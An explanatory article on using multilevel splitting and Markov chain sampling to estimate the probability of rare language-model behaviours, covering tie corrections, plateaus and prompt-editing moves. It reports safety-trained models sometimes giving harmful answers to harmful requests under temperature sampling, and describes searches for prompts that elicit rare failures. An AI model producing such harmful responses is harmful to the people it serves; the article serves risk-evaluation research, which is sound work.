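# Multilevel splitting for rare behaviours of language models

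## What does multilevel splitting measure, and which probability of a language model is meant?

Multilevel splitting is a Monte Carlo method (one based on repeated random simulation) for estimating the probability of an event so rare that ordinary simulation would hardly ever produce it. The user places intermediate stages between typical behaviour and the rare event, copies the simulations that have come furthest, discards the rest, and multiplies together the fractions that passed each stage. For instance, a probability of one in a million becomes a product of six fractions of about one in ten, each easy to measure. OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, a page in the documentation of a software library for uncertainty calculations, traces the idea to work by Kahn and Harris in neutron physics in 1951. Other fields developed their own versions, including "multilevel splitting" (Glasserman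 and colleagues, 1999), "subset simulation" for engineering reliability (Au and Beck, 2001), and "adaptive multilevel splitting" (Cérou and Guyader, 2007).

Researchers are interested in applying multilevel splitting to language models because the models are used at such a large scale. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report of 2.5 billion messages a day to ChatGPT, and point out that a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ could then occur thousands of times a day. This calculation, which gives 2,500, assumes that a behaviour has a single probability. For a language model, the term could refer to at least four different probabilities, which can differ by orders of magnitude.

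A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The text it receives is called the prompt. The model uses the prompt to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The program running the model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the response is complete. This procedure is called autoregressive sampling. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) call the sampled sequence of tokens a trajectory in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrowing the physics term for the path of a system through time.

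Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. At temperature 1 the draws follow the model's own probabilities, and lower values favour the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, so each prompt has a single response.

### What direct sampling costs

A rare event is a precisely defined behaviour whose probability is too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling here means direct Monte Carlo: draw n independent samples from the unmodified system and report the fraction that show the event. If each sample shows it with probability p, that fraction has variance p(1 − p)/n. The relative error is the standard deviation divided by p, which Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, write as

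√((1 − p) / (np)).

For small p this is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of events. An error of 10% therefore requires about a hundred sightings whatever the event, and at p = 10⁻⁶ that takes about 10⁸ samples. Researchers often use fewer. Liu and colleagues' figure of around 10⁶ samples for a probability around 10⁻⁵ gives about ten sightings and a relative error of about 32%. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran small models on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to get reference values for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁹, even this many inputs gives only about four sightings and an error near 48%. Their models had one to four layers and produced a single token per run. When a large model writes long responses and a classifier must grade each one, nearly no one can collect 10⁸ samples to estimate a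 single probability.

With far fewer samples, a tester will usually not see the event at all. For example, if an event has probability 10⁻⁶, a tester who draws 10⁵ samples has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Wu and Hilton add that a tester who sees no occurrences cannot tell whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

### The splitting identity and the algorithm

Splitting needs a number S that measures how close a sample has come to the event. Let the event be S ≥ L_K, and choose lower thresholds L_1 < L_2 < … < L_{K−1} on the way to it. These thresholds are the levels. Set L_0 to minus infinity, so that every sample passes it. A sample that reaches L_k has necessarily reached L_{k−1}, so

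P(S ≥ L_k) = P(S ≥ L_k | S ≥ L_{k−1}) × P(S ≥ L_{k−1}).

Expanding the last factor in the same way, down to L_0, gives the splitting identity:

P(S ≥ L_K) = ∏ P(S ≥ L_k | S ≥ L_{k−1}), with k running from 1 to K.

It is exact for any choice of levels. The hard part is estimating the conditional probabilities, because each of them calls for samples from the region above the previous level, and direct sampling seldom lands there. The algorithm gets such samples by recycling the ones it already has:

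1. Draw N samples, say 1,000, from the unmodified system and score them. Each member of this population is a particle (some papers write "walker").
2. Set the next level at a score that a chosen share of the particles reaches, often the best tenth, and record the fraction at or above it.
3. Discard the particles below the level. Copy survivors, picked at random, until there are 1,000 again.
4. Refresh the copies. Many are now duplicates, so give each one fresh randomness while keeping the population spread as the original distribution would be above the level.
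5. Score the population and go back to step 2. When the next level would pass the threshold that defines the event, put it at the threshold, record the last fraction and multiply all the fractions.

If each of five levels keeps a tenth of the particles, and 370 of the 1,000 particles in the next population show the event, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.37, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁶.

The product gives the probability that S reaches the last level. This equals the probability of the event only if reaching the last level is the same as the event occurring, a condition that *SCARCE* (2026) states explicitly. The condition matters because the method can use two different scores. The event score is the number given to a finished text or episode, and the event occurs when it reaches a fixed threshold. The guiding score determines which particles to copy, and some papers call it a "reaction coordinate" or "importance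 function". The two scores can be the same, but if they differ, the final count must still use the event score.

To see how many samples splitting can save, suppose that p = 10⁻⁶, that there are six levels with conditional probabilities of 0.1, and that we can draw 1,000 independent samples at each level from the correct conditional distribution. This last assumption is a poor fit for text. Under it, each fraction is a direct Monte Carlo estimate of 0.1, with a squared relative error of 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. The squared relative errors of independent factors very nearly add, so the product has a squared relative error of about 6 × 0.009 = 0.054, which is a relative error of about 23% from 6,000 samples. Direct Monte Carlo would need about 1.9 × 10⁷ samples to match this, and 6,000 samples would have only a 0.6% chance of including the event at least once.

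Step 2 keeps a constant share of the population because equal conditional probabilities are the best choice for a given number of levels and samples, as Bréhier (2015) recalls in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset also worked out how much computation the algorithm needs when it removes a small fixed number of particles at a time from a large population. In the same ideal setting, and excluding sorting time, a relative error of ε takes about ((ln p)² − ln p)/ε² draws. For a 10% error, that is about 5,500 draws at p = 10⁻³, 20,500 at 10⁻⁶ and 45,000 at 10⁻⁹, where direct Monte Carlo needs 10⁵, 10⁸ and 10¹¹. At p = 0.05, splitting still needs more than half as many draws as direct Monte Carlo, so it is hardly worth using.

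Real runs have larger errors, partly because the survivors of one level seed the next, so the fractions are not independent. OpenTURNS gives an upper bound on the error for fully correlated fractions. In the six-level example, this bound is the sum of the six 9.5% errors, or 57%.

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) applied the method, which came from engineering, to neural networks. In their image experiments, they drew random perturbations that changed no pixel by more than a set amount, and scored each one by how much the network's output for the strongest other class exceeded its output for the original class. Pixel values and scores are both continuous, so small random steps can refresh the copies, and the levels can be arbitrarily close together. They also tested a small network that classifies pairs of car trajectories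 as colliding or not. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could fail, and splitting found a failure for all 172. Direct Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ samples missed the eight rarest and took about three minutes per run, compared with three seconds for splitting. However, that network has only six inputs, and the image experiments needed more refreshing as the dimension grew.

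### Four probabilities of one model

An image classifier gives one answer per input, so Webb and colleagues could randomise only the input. With a language model, the prompt, the response or both can be random, and papers have used "the probability of a rare output" to mean different quantities.

In the fixed-prompt probability, the prompt stays constant and the response varies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define it as the chance that a judge (a classifier that grades responses) rates a response sampled for a given query as harmful. Dorman and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also work with this probability.

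The greedy probability is the chance that a prompt drawn at random from a stated distribution produces a response showing the event when the model decodes greedily. Each prompt then has one response, so only the prompt is random. Wu and Hilton built prompts from independently drawn tokens and estimated how often a chosen token would rank first as the model's next token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) keeps that set-up. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies it to whole responses that run on too long or repeat themselves.

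When the prompt and response are both random, the joint probability is the fixed-prompt probability averaged over the prompt distribution. The episode probability applies to agents, which are models that act over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. It is the probability that the whole episode has a given property, and the randomness includes the environment's behaviour.

A hypothetical assistant shows how much these probabilities can differ. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is an awkwardly worded request to which the model, sampled at temperature 1, gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time. On every other prompt the chance is 10⁻⁸. Greedy decoding gives a harmless answer to every prompt.

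- The fixed-prompt probability is 10⁻² for the awkward request and 10⁻⁸ for any other.
- The greedy probability is 0.
- The joint probability is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² plus about 10⁻⁸, or roughly 10⁻⁶.
- If an agent calls this model 200 times in an episode, each time with a fresh prompt from the same distribution, and a single dangerous answer counts as failure, the episode probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Real models show a gap of this kind between greedy and sampled responses. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without using jailbreak prompts. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B the shares were 0.3% and 17.9%. A request counts towards the sampled share even if only one of its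 10,000 responses is harmful, so its fixed-prompt probability may be only about 10⁻⁴. The sampled share is also very sensitive to the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would add about 63% of the requests to the count through those errors alone. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's error rate is lower than that, unless its errors depend on which model wrote the text.

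Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a query can change the probability of the behaviour by several orders of magnitude, and they conclude that the figure for one query is a poor guide to deployment. This weakens the usual motivation for this work, which is that models receive billions of messages a day. Calculating how often a behaviour would occur across those messages requires the joint probability, averaged over what people actually send, but the method that Liu and colleagues propose estimates the probability for a fixed prompt. *Iterative Unalignment* also begins with a billion users running agents and a one-in-a-billion failure, then estimates the probability of failure for a single prompt.

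Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, are more careful about the step from one to the other. They call the fixed-prompt probability of a query its elicitation probability and derive several deployment figures from it. One is the behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. Another is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries with elicitation probabilities p_1, …, p_n goes wrong when the model answers each once, which is 1 − ∏(1 − p_i). For the made-up assistant the behaviour frequency at a threshold of one half is zero, yet the aggregate risk over a million random prompts is about 63%. (Angell and colleagues, in a footnote with the same round numbers, approximate this chance by n times the probability and get 1. The shortcut works only while the product is well below 1.)

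A prompt distribution also has to be one that somebody cares about. Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts from random vectors and the vocabulary of a second language model, and changing that second model changes the estimates substantially. They say that their probabilities are for comparing models under common conditions and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use.

Decoding settings are also part of the definition. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) counts a prompt as failed if any of up to 32 responses is harmful. With 32 responses, a per-response probability of 10⁻⁴ becomes a per-prompt probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻³. Some of its tests also sample each token only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, so a response that needs a token outside this set at any step has probability zero.

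### Two forms of splitting

The choice of target affects step 4 of the algorithm, where copies must diverge. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset distinguish a static setting, in which a particle is a finished object, from a dynamic one, in which it is a process still under way.

When particles are complete objects, such as whole prompts, a copy is identical to its parent until something changes it. The usual solution is a Markov chain move, a random change designed to preserve the distribution of samples above the current level. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, the program proposes a change and scores the result. It keeps the old sample if the new one falls below the level or fails a random test that corrects for how likely each version is. Eshra and colleagues change their prompts this way, by altering the underlying random vectors, and Webb and colleagues used Metropolis–Hastings moves on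 images.

These moves take a lot of computation, which the ideal calculation leaves out. For the car trajectories, Webb and colleagues used 10,000 particles and up to 1,000 moves per particle. At 1,000 moves, that is ten million network evaluations per level. The six-level example needs five rounds of refreshing, or 5 × 10⁷ evaluations, for an ideal error of about 7%. Direct Monte Carlo reaches 7% at p = 10⁻⁶ with 1.9 × 10⁸ evaluations, so the saving falls from three-thousandfold to less than fourfold. Webb and colleagues also found that 100 moves worked about as well on the collision network when a tenth of the particles survived each level, which would raise the saving to nearly fortyfold. For a language model, each evaluation means generating and grading a full response.

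Trajectories that unfold over time need no such moves. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes a scheme in which all particles start from the same point and each one that reaches a threshold yields a fixed number of copies. The copies follow the original process and separate because each continues with its own random draws. The probability estimate is the number of particles that reach the event, divided by the product of the starting number and the copying factors. Liu and colleagues do something similar with prefixes, the parts of responses generated so far, and draw every token from the original model.

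Both forms measure the tail of a distribution without changing the distribution. Bréhier contrasts this with importance sampling, the other classical method for rare events, which draws from an altered distribution that makes the event common and then weights each sample to correct for this.

The fixed-prompt probability suits the unfolding form because sampling supplies new randomness at every token. The unfolding form doesn't work for the greedy probability, because two copies of a half-finished greedy response would continue identically, so the prompts have to be varied instead. For the joint probability, one could treat the prompt as the start of the trajectory and split from there, but this can fail without any visible sign. With the made-up assistant, a starting population of 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of not containing the awkward request, and continued sampling cannot add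 it. The resulting estimate would then be near 10⁻⁸, a hundred times too low. Agent episodes unfold over time and seem suited to copying midway, provided the tester can also copy the files, web pages and tools as they were at that moment.

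## Why do results for continuous inputs not carry over to text?

In the ideal case, splitting needs about 20,500 draws to estimate p = 10⁻⁶ with a 10% error. This figure depends on two conditions that Bréhier sets out. The score must have a continuous distribution, so that two samples almost never get the same score, and the program must be able to draw independent samples from above any level. Scores on text often break the first condition, and the usual formula can then be wrong by orders of magnitude, however many samples the program draws. Statisticians have known how to correct this error since about 2015. The second condition is harder to meet and causes most of the difficulty with text.

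### The ideal result

The theory is simplest for a version of the algorithm that removes one particle at a time. The program starts with N independent samples. At each step it removes the particle with the lowest score and replaces it with a new independent sample, drawn from the original distribution restricted to scores above the one it removed. It stops when every particle has reached the threshold that defines the event. Each removal keeps a fraction 1 − 1/N of the population, so after J removals the estimate is

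p̂ = (1 − 1/N)^J.

The run-to-run variation in J is easier to work out if we measure progress by −ln P(S > s) instead of the raw score s. This measure rises from 0 at the lowest scores to −ln p at the event, or 13.8 if p is one in a million. If the score is continuous, each replacement lands above the particle it replaces by a random amount that, on this scale, is exponentially distributed with mean 1, wherever the old particle was. Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, treats each particle's successive replacements as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that arrive at random at a constant rate. The total number of removals J then has a Poisson distribution with mean −N ln p.

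Averaging p̂ over this distribution gives exactly p, so the estimate is unbiased. Its squared relative error is p^(−1/N) − 1, which is close to −ln p / N when N is large. With 1,000 particles and p = 10⁻⁶, the program makes about 13,800 removals and the relative error is about 12%. The formula doesn't depend on the dimension of the input or the shape of the score.

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset relax the first condition slightly by showing that the score has to be continuous only below the threshold. Ties among samples that already show the event are therefore allowed, so a judge can give every dangerous response the same top score. They call the second condition a "severe limitation" in practice. Metropolis–Hastings moves leave each copy correlated with its parent, and Bréhier's analysis covers them only in the limit of infinitely many moves.

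### How ties break the formula

Ties, where two or more samples have exactly the same score, are common on text. A judge may grade from 0 to 10, or a classifier may report the same rounded value for everything plainly harmless. Under greedy decoding, different prompts can also produce the same response and therefore the same score. Starting from continuous inputs doesn't prevent ties. Eshra and colleagues build prompts from continuous vectors, but their program replaces each vector with the nearest token, so every vector in a region gives the same prompt and the same score.

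Suppose that 90% of texts score exactly 0 and the rest have distinct scores above 0. We estimate the probability of scoring above 0, which is 0.10, using N = 100 particles, about 90 of which start at 0. The estimate depends on whether a replacement must score above the removed particle or may equal it, a choice that makes no difference for continuous scores.

- If each replacement must score above 0, the program makes about 90 removals before the zeros are gone. The estimate is 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40, four times too high.
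- If each replacement may score 0 or more, nine out of ten replacements are zeros again and need removing in turn. The program makes about 900 removals, and the estimate is 0.99⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴, nearly a thousand times too low.

More particles don't help. As N grows, the two answers settle at e^(−0.9) ≈ 0.41 and e^(−9) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

Ties cause little error unless many texts share a score. If 10% of the remaining population shares a score, either answer is off by less than 1%, but at 50% the error is over 20%. Every score on text is discrete, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many texts. In practice, though, a score that differs for almost every text behaves like a continuous one.

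With several large ties, the errors multiply. Suppose a score has six steps, each passed by a tenth of the samples, so that p = 10⁻⁶. The estimate is about 4.5 × 10⁻³ if replacements must score strictly higher, and about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁴ if equal scores are allowed. Requiring a strictly higher score also limits how small the estimate can be. If a judge grades from 0 to 10, a particle can be replaced at most ten times on its way to the top grade, so the formula cannot give an estimate much below e^(−10), or 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, even if the true probability is one in a billion.

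Walter tested the problem on a simulated random path in two dimensions, with a time step so coarse that about 60% of paths never rose above their starting score. Direct sampling estimated the event's probability at 0.068. Walter's formulas imply that the uncorrected estimates should centre on roughly 0.094 with strict replacement and 0.037 without it. Over 10,000 runs with 300 particles each, the uncorrected estimates were clearly wrong, while three corrected ones all averaged 0.068.

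### Repairing the count

The simplest fix is to remove all tied particles together and multiply the estimate by the fraction that remains. In the example, this removes 90 of 100 particles at once and gives the correct factor, 10/100. In general, if r of the N particles share the lowest score, the factor is 1 − r/N.

Walter gives a different factor when replacements may tie, (N − 1)/(N − 1 + r), where r is the total number of particles removed at a given score, counting repeats. With 900 removals at score 0, this is 99/999, or about 0.099. Both corrections are unbiased and reduce to the ordinary formula when no two scores are equal, so a user doesn't need to know in advance whether the score has ties.

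The program can also break ties at random. It attaches an independent random number between 0 and 1 to each sample and compares these numbers when two scores are equal. No two samples then tie, so the Poisson result holds again. In the example, the program still draws about 900 texts that score 0, but it counts a removal only when the new text's number is higher than the replaced text's. About 230 removals count, so the estimate is 0.99²³⁰, or about 0.099.

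| Treatment of the tie | Texts drawn that score 0 | Removals counted | Typical estimate (truth 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace strictly above, ignore ties | 90 | 90 | 0.40 |
| Replace at or above, ignore ties | 900 | 900 | 0.0001 |
| Remove all ties together | 90 | 90 | 0.10 |
| Replace at or above, corrected factor | 900 | 900 | 0.099 |
| Break ties at random | 900 | 230 | 0.099 |

Breaking ties with a random number fixes the formula but doesn't make the search easier, because the number is unrelated to the text. A text that scores 0 and has the number 0.99 is no closer to a positive score than one with the number 0.01. An exact sampler still works, because once a text that scores 0 needs a number above 0.99 to qualify, nearly all qualifying texts score above 0, and the sampler returns one of them. But a Markov chain has to find such a text starting from one that scores 0, with no guidance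 from the random number.

Splitting that removes a large share of the particles at once has the same weakness if the program uses the preset share to be kept as the factor, as in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011). Webb and colleagues note that the true fraction equals that share only if all the scores are distinct. If 35% of the particles tie for the best score and the program keeps them all but records 0.1, the factor is 3.5 times too small. After six such levels, the estimate is about 1,800 times too small. Webb and colleagues' program avoids this error by counting the particles at or above the level.

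### Plateaus, jumps and extinction

Counting ties correctly does not reduce the number of draws needed to get past a large one. A plateau is a set of texts with the same score, and how hard it is to get past depends on Δ, the share of samples at or above that score that are strictly above it. Removing all tied samples together estimates Δ by direct Monte Carlo, with a squared relative error of (1 − Δ)/(NΔ). Accepting replacements with the same score reduces this error to about (1 − Δ)/N, but each particle then needs about 1/Δ draws to leave the plateau. For the same total number of draws, the two methods are equally accurate, and neither is more accurate than direct sampling on that step.

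For a plateau with Δ = 10⁻⁴, getting the error down to 10% takes about a million draws. If the scores rose continuously over the same range, it would ideally take about 9,400. In the extreme case, the judge returns only yes or no, so there are no intermediate levels and splitting is the same as direct Monte Carlo.

Many scores probably rise gradually over part of their range and jump elsewhere. For example, a classifier's score might rise gradually through borderline responses and then jump straight to failure. If one response in 100 reaches the top of the gradual part and one in 10,000 of those fails, the probability of failure is p = 10⁻⁶. The last step then needs about a million draws for a 10% error, a hundred times fewer than the 10⁸ needed for direct sampling, as long as the program can draw independent responses from the borderline region. With only 1,000 particles, however, there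 is a 90% chance that none of them fails.

One way a program can fail on a plateau is by setting the same level repeatedly. If 90% of particles score 0 and the program keeps the best fifth, it will set the next level at 0. Every particle is at or above that level, so the program records a fraction of 1 and repeats the step without progress. Webb and colleagues added a stopping rule for events that may be impossible, under which the program reports zero once the running estimate falls below a preset minimum. The estimate doesn't change on a plateau, so this rule never takes effect. The Markov chain also accepts every move that stays on the plateau, so its acceptance rate can look healthy while the program is stuck.

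If the program requires strictly higher scores, it can lose every particle at once. This happens when all the particles share the same score, so none is above it and none is left to copy. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) call this extinction in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*. If the event has not yet occurred, the run returns 0.

The method is unbiased only if these zeros are included in the average. For a plateau with Δ = 0.001 and 100 independent particles, about 90% of runs end in extinction. Since the average over all runs is correct, the surviving runs must average about 0.0105. A tester who discards the zeros as crashes will therefore overestimate the probability about tenfold.

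Plateaus also cause trouble when only a few particles get past them. If 1,000 particles reach a plateau with Δ = 0.01, about ten get through, and those ten become the parents of the whole next population. Walter warns that the population can lose diversity from level to level in this way when Markov chain moves make the copies. His remedy is to keep every sample found at or above the current level and pick starting points for new moves from this growing collection.

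### What else a continuous input provides

Apart from the problem of ties in the score, it is harder to produce new samples above a level with text, which lacks most of the properties that make this easier for continuous inputs.

Gradients, which give the direction in which a quantity changes fastest, are harder to use with text. Parulekar and Liu run splitting on a continuous vector and refresh the copies with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a Markov chain method that uses gradients to propose moves. A language model also has gradients with respect to the vectors that represent its input tokens, but a small step along one usually ends at a vector that doesn't correspond to any token. The search is slower without gradients but still possible, because subset simulation only requires running a system on an input and reading the output, as *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements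 of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* points out.

A more serious problem is that edits to text can't be made arbitrarily small. With an image, if too many moves fall below the level, the program can keep halving the step size until most succeed. This works because a tiny change in the pixels makes only a tiny change in a continuous score. The smallest edit to a text is one token. A prompt of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about two million one-token substitutions. These have no natural order from small to large, although a second model can supply one by ranking replacements by likelihood.

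A move can also change the length of a text by adding or removing tokens, whereas an image keeps the same number of pixels after every move. A Metropolis–Hastings move that changes length has to correct for any difference between the probability of proposing the change and the probability of proposing its reverse. Allowing only substitutions avoids this correction, but then no particle can change length, so every later text has the same length as one of the few early texts that survived.

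Smoothness is perhaps the most important property lost in moving from continuous inputs to text. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) shows how useful it is. The paper assumes that the input has a bounded density on a d-dimensional cube, that the score is Lipschitz (it changes by at most a known constant L times the distance moved), and that the score is not too flat near the failure threshold. The algorithm divides the cube into smaller cubes and evaluates the score at each centre. If that score exceeds the threshold by more than L times half the small cube's width, every point in the small cube must fail, so the algorithm needs no further evaluations there. This gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the failure probability.

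One could define the distance between two texts as the number of tokens in which they differ. Any score between 0 and 1 is then Lipschitz with L = 1, but this tells us nothing, because it allows a single edit to take the score from 0 to 1. Some edits do nearly that: adding the word "not" can reverse a request. To be useful, L would have to be much smaller than 1, and whether it is for a given model and score is an empirical question. (Smoothness is no cure for high dimension either. The guaranteed error of Bernard and colleagues' method shrinks as n^(−1/(d−1)) after n evaluations, so in 20 dimensions halving the bound takes about 520,000 times as many.)

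Splitting can also fail on engineering problems with continuous inputs and smooth scores, so good results on some of these problems don't guarantee good results on others. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, argues that the method extrapolates from an initial Monte Carlo sample towards the failure region, relying on implicit assumptions that users have no good way to check. For instance, a tenth of all inputs might reach a score of 0.8 and never go higher, while the inputs that can lead to failure start at 0.3. The first few levels would then discard the inputs that can lead to failure.

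### Discrete problems where splitting works

Splitting can also be applied to discrete inputs. Walter tested it on counting the solutions of a logical formula with 75 true-or-false variables and 325 clauses. Each clause lists several conditions, at least one of which must hold. The score is the number of clauses that an assignment satisfies, so it is always a whole number, and the event is a score of 325. The probability that a random assignment satisfies the whole formula is about 5.98 × 10⁻²⁰, a reference value from Botev and Kroese with a stated error of 0.03%. That is about 2,260 solutions among 2⁷⁵ assignments. Gupta and Juneja (2026), in *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation*, cite Botev and Kroese's 2012 work for applying splitting to static problems, in which no process unfolds over time.

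Walter's program moved through the assignments by redrawing one variable at a time while keeping the score at or above the current level. With 1,000 particles and replacements that could tie, the relative error over 100 runs was about 18%, using roughly 170,000 samples per run. Direct sampling would need about 5 × 10²⁰ samples. Walter also ran a method that replaces the whole-number score with a specially built continuous one, using a similar amount of computation. Its relative error was 33%, compared with the roughly 12% predicted by the ideal theory. He attributes the gap to imperfect sampling from above each level and concludes that making a problem continuous can make this sampling harder.

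The logical formula has several advantages over text, though. Changing one variable affects only the clauses that contain it, so the score usually changes only slightly. Every string of 75 true-or-false values is a valid input, and all of them are equally likely. Checking an assignment takes almost no time, while checking a text may require generating a full response from a large model and grading it with a second model. The example shows that splitting can handle ties and discrete inputs when small changes to the input make small changes to the score. Eshra and colleagues connect their piecewise-constant score to work by Chan and colleagues (2022) on subset simulation with discrete responses, but with a language model, a small change to the prompt is not guaranteed to make a small change to the score.

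Text generation more closely resembles the processes that Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues studied, which advance in discrete time steps. Each particle is a path, and its score is the highest value that a guiding function reaches along the way. When the program removes a path, it copies a surviving one up to the first step at which that path exceeded the current level, then continues the copy with new random draws. This copying creates ties even if the guiding function never takes the same value twice. If the surviving path reached its maximum at the step where the copy branches off, and the copy never exceeds that value, both paths have the same score. In a language model, this could happen when one striking phrase raises the guiding function's value and all the continuations are milder.

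Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased in this setting for any guiding function and any number of particles. The program must retire every path at or below the level, including ties, copy only paths strictly above it, and multiply by the fraction that remains. The proof doesn't require independent draws from above each level, because the original process supplies the new continuations. Under these rules, failing to meet either of Bréhier's two conditions doesn't bias the estimate.

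A poor guiding function can give the estimate a high variance. Most runs can then come out too low while a rare run comes out very high, and the average is correct only over a great many runs. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues discuss cases in which different guiding functions gave confidence intervals that didn't overlap, although every estimate was unbiased.

### Which assumptions can be repaired?

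If a program could draw independent texts from above any level, with random numbers to break ties, the ideal result would apply in full. Even a plateau with Δ = 10⁻⁴ would add only about 9.2 draws per particle. Gradients, step sizes, changes of length and smoothness would no longer matter, because they affect only how well a Markov chain approximates such draws. The result therefore depends mainly on being able to sample above a level, since random tie-breaking can make up for a score that isn't continuous.

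How much this matters depends on which probability the tester wants. The proof for step-by-step processes covers the fixed-prompt probability, though the tester still has to find a guiding score that keeps the variance low. The proof doesn't help with the greedy probability, where the quality of the estimate is limited by how well the moves change one prompt into another above the same level.

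## How can a Markov chain move through text without leaving a level?

When splitting works on whole prompts or whole responses, the Markov chain that refreshes the copies has to visit the texts above the current level in the right proportions. If one of these texts is twice as probable as another under the original distribution p, the chain should visit it twice as often. The target distribution is therefore

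π(x) ∝ p(x) · 1{S(x) ≥ L},

where 1{S(x) ≥ L} equals 1 for a text at or above the level and 0 for any other. To turn this into exact probabilities, we would have to divide by P(S ≥ L), which is the very number that splitting is trying to estimate. The Metropolis–Hastings rule gets around this because it uses only ratios.

### The acceptance rule at a level

Suppose the current text is x and the program proposes a candidate x′ with probability q(x′ | x). The chain preserves π if moves from x to x′ are as frequent as moves back, a condition known as detailed balance:

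π(x) q(x′ | x) A(x → x′) = π(x′) q(x | x′) A(x′ → x).

Here A is the probability of accepting the candidate. To waste as few candidates as possible, we set the larger of the two acceptance probabilities to 1 and solve for the other. The unknown constant cancels, and the current text is already above the level, so the rule becomes

A(x → x′) = 1{S(x′) ≥ L} · min(1, p(x′) q(x | x′) / (p(x) q(x′ | x))).

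If the program rejects the candidate, it keeps x and counts it again as a sample.

A candidate must therefore pass both a level test and a likelihood test. The order doesn't affect the result, but running the likelihood test first can save a lot of computation, because responses are then generated only for the candidates that pass it. When the candidate is a prompt, the likelihood test takes one or two passes through the model that defines p, while the level test may require generating a full response and running a judge on it.

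### Editing a prompt

Suppose that p is itself a left-to-right language model. A simple edit picks a position i at random, draws a new token x′_i from p(· | x_{<i}), where x_{<i} stands for the tokens before position i, and leaves the later tokens alone. The new prompt's probability relative to the old one is

p(x′)/p(x) = [p(x′_i | x_{<i}) / p(x_i | x_{<i})] × ∏_{j>i} [p(x_j | x′_{<j}) / p(x_j | x_{<j})].

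The first bracket cancels against the proposal probabilities, leaving the product over the later tokens. This product compares how likely the rest of the prompt is after the new token and after the old one. If the edit makes the rest 50 times less likely, the program accepts it at most 2% of the time. For example, in "The bank raised its interest rates", "cat" is a plausible word after "The", but it makes "raised its interest rates" much less likely. A less obvious mismatch can also produce a factor of 50, because an average fall of 18% in each token's probability is enough over 20 later tokens.

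The ideal edit is Gibbs sampling, which draws the new token from its distribution given the text on both sides and so would always pass the likelihood test. But a left-to-right model can compute that distribution only by trying every token in the vocabulary, which could mean 100,000 trial prompts for one edit. Practical edits take less computation but are less exact.

| Edit | What it needs | How it usually fails |
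|---|---|---|
| Replace a token with any other, uniformly | Only the probability of each prompt | Nearly every candidate is nonsense |
| Redraw a token from the left context | A left-to-right model of prompts | The later tokens don't fit |
| Redraw a token with a masked model | A second model that reads both sides | It seldom offers the odd wordings that some failures need |
| Choose a replacement using gradients | Model weights and a differentiable score | The gradient misjudges a jump as large as a whole token |
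| Rewrite a block of tokens | A model that can fill gaps and give the probability of what it wrote | Acceptance falls as the block grows |

A masked language model learns to fill in a blank from the words on both sides of it. Because the blank hides the old token, a single run gives both the probability of proposing the new token and the probability of proposing the old one back. If the model's probabilities match those implied by p, nearly every candidate passes the likelihood test. But a masked model trained on clean prose will rarely propose misspellings or stray code. If failures depend on such text, the chain is still correct in principle but may take far too long to find those failures.

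Gibbs with gradients and related methods use one backward pass to estimate how each possible token swap would change the target's log-probability, then favour the swaps with the largest estimated increase. A level makes this harder because the indicator 1{S(x) ≥ L} is flat on both sides of the level. It therefore has no useful gradient, and the sampler has to use the gradient of the score S instead.

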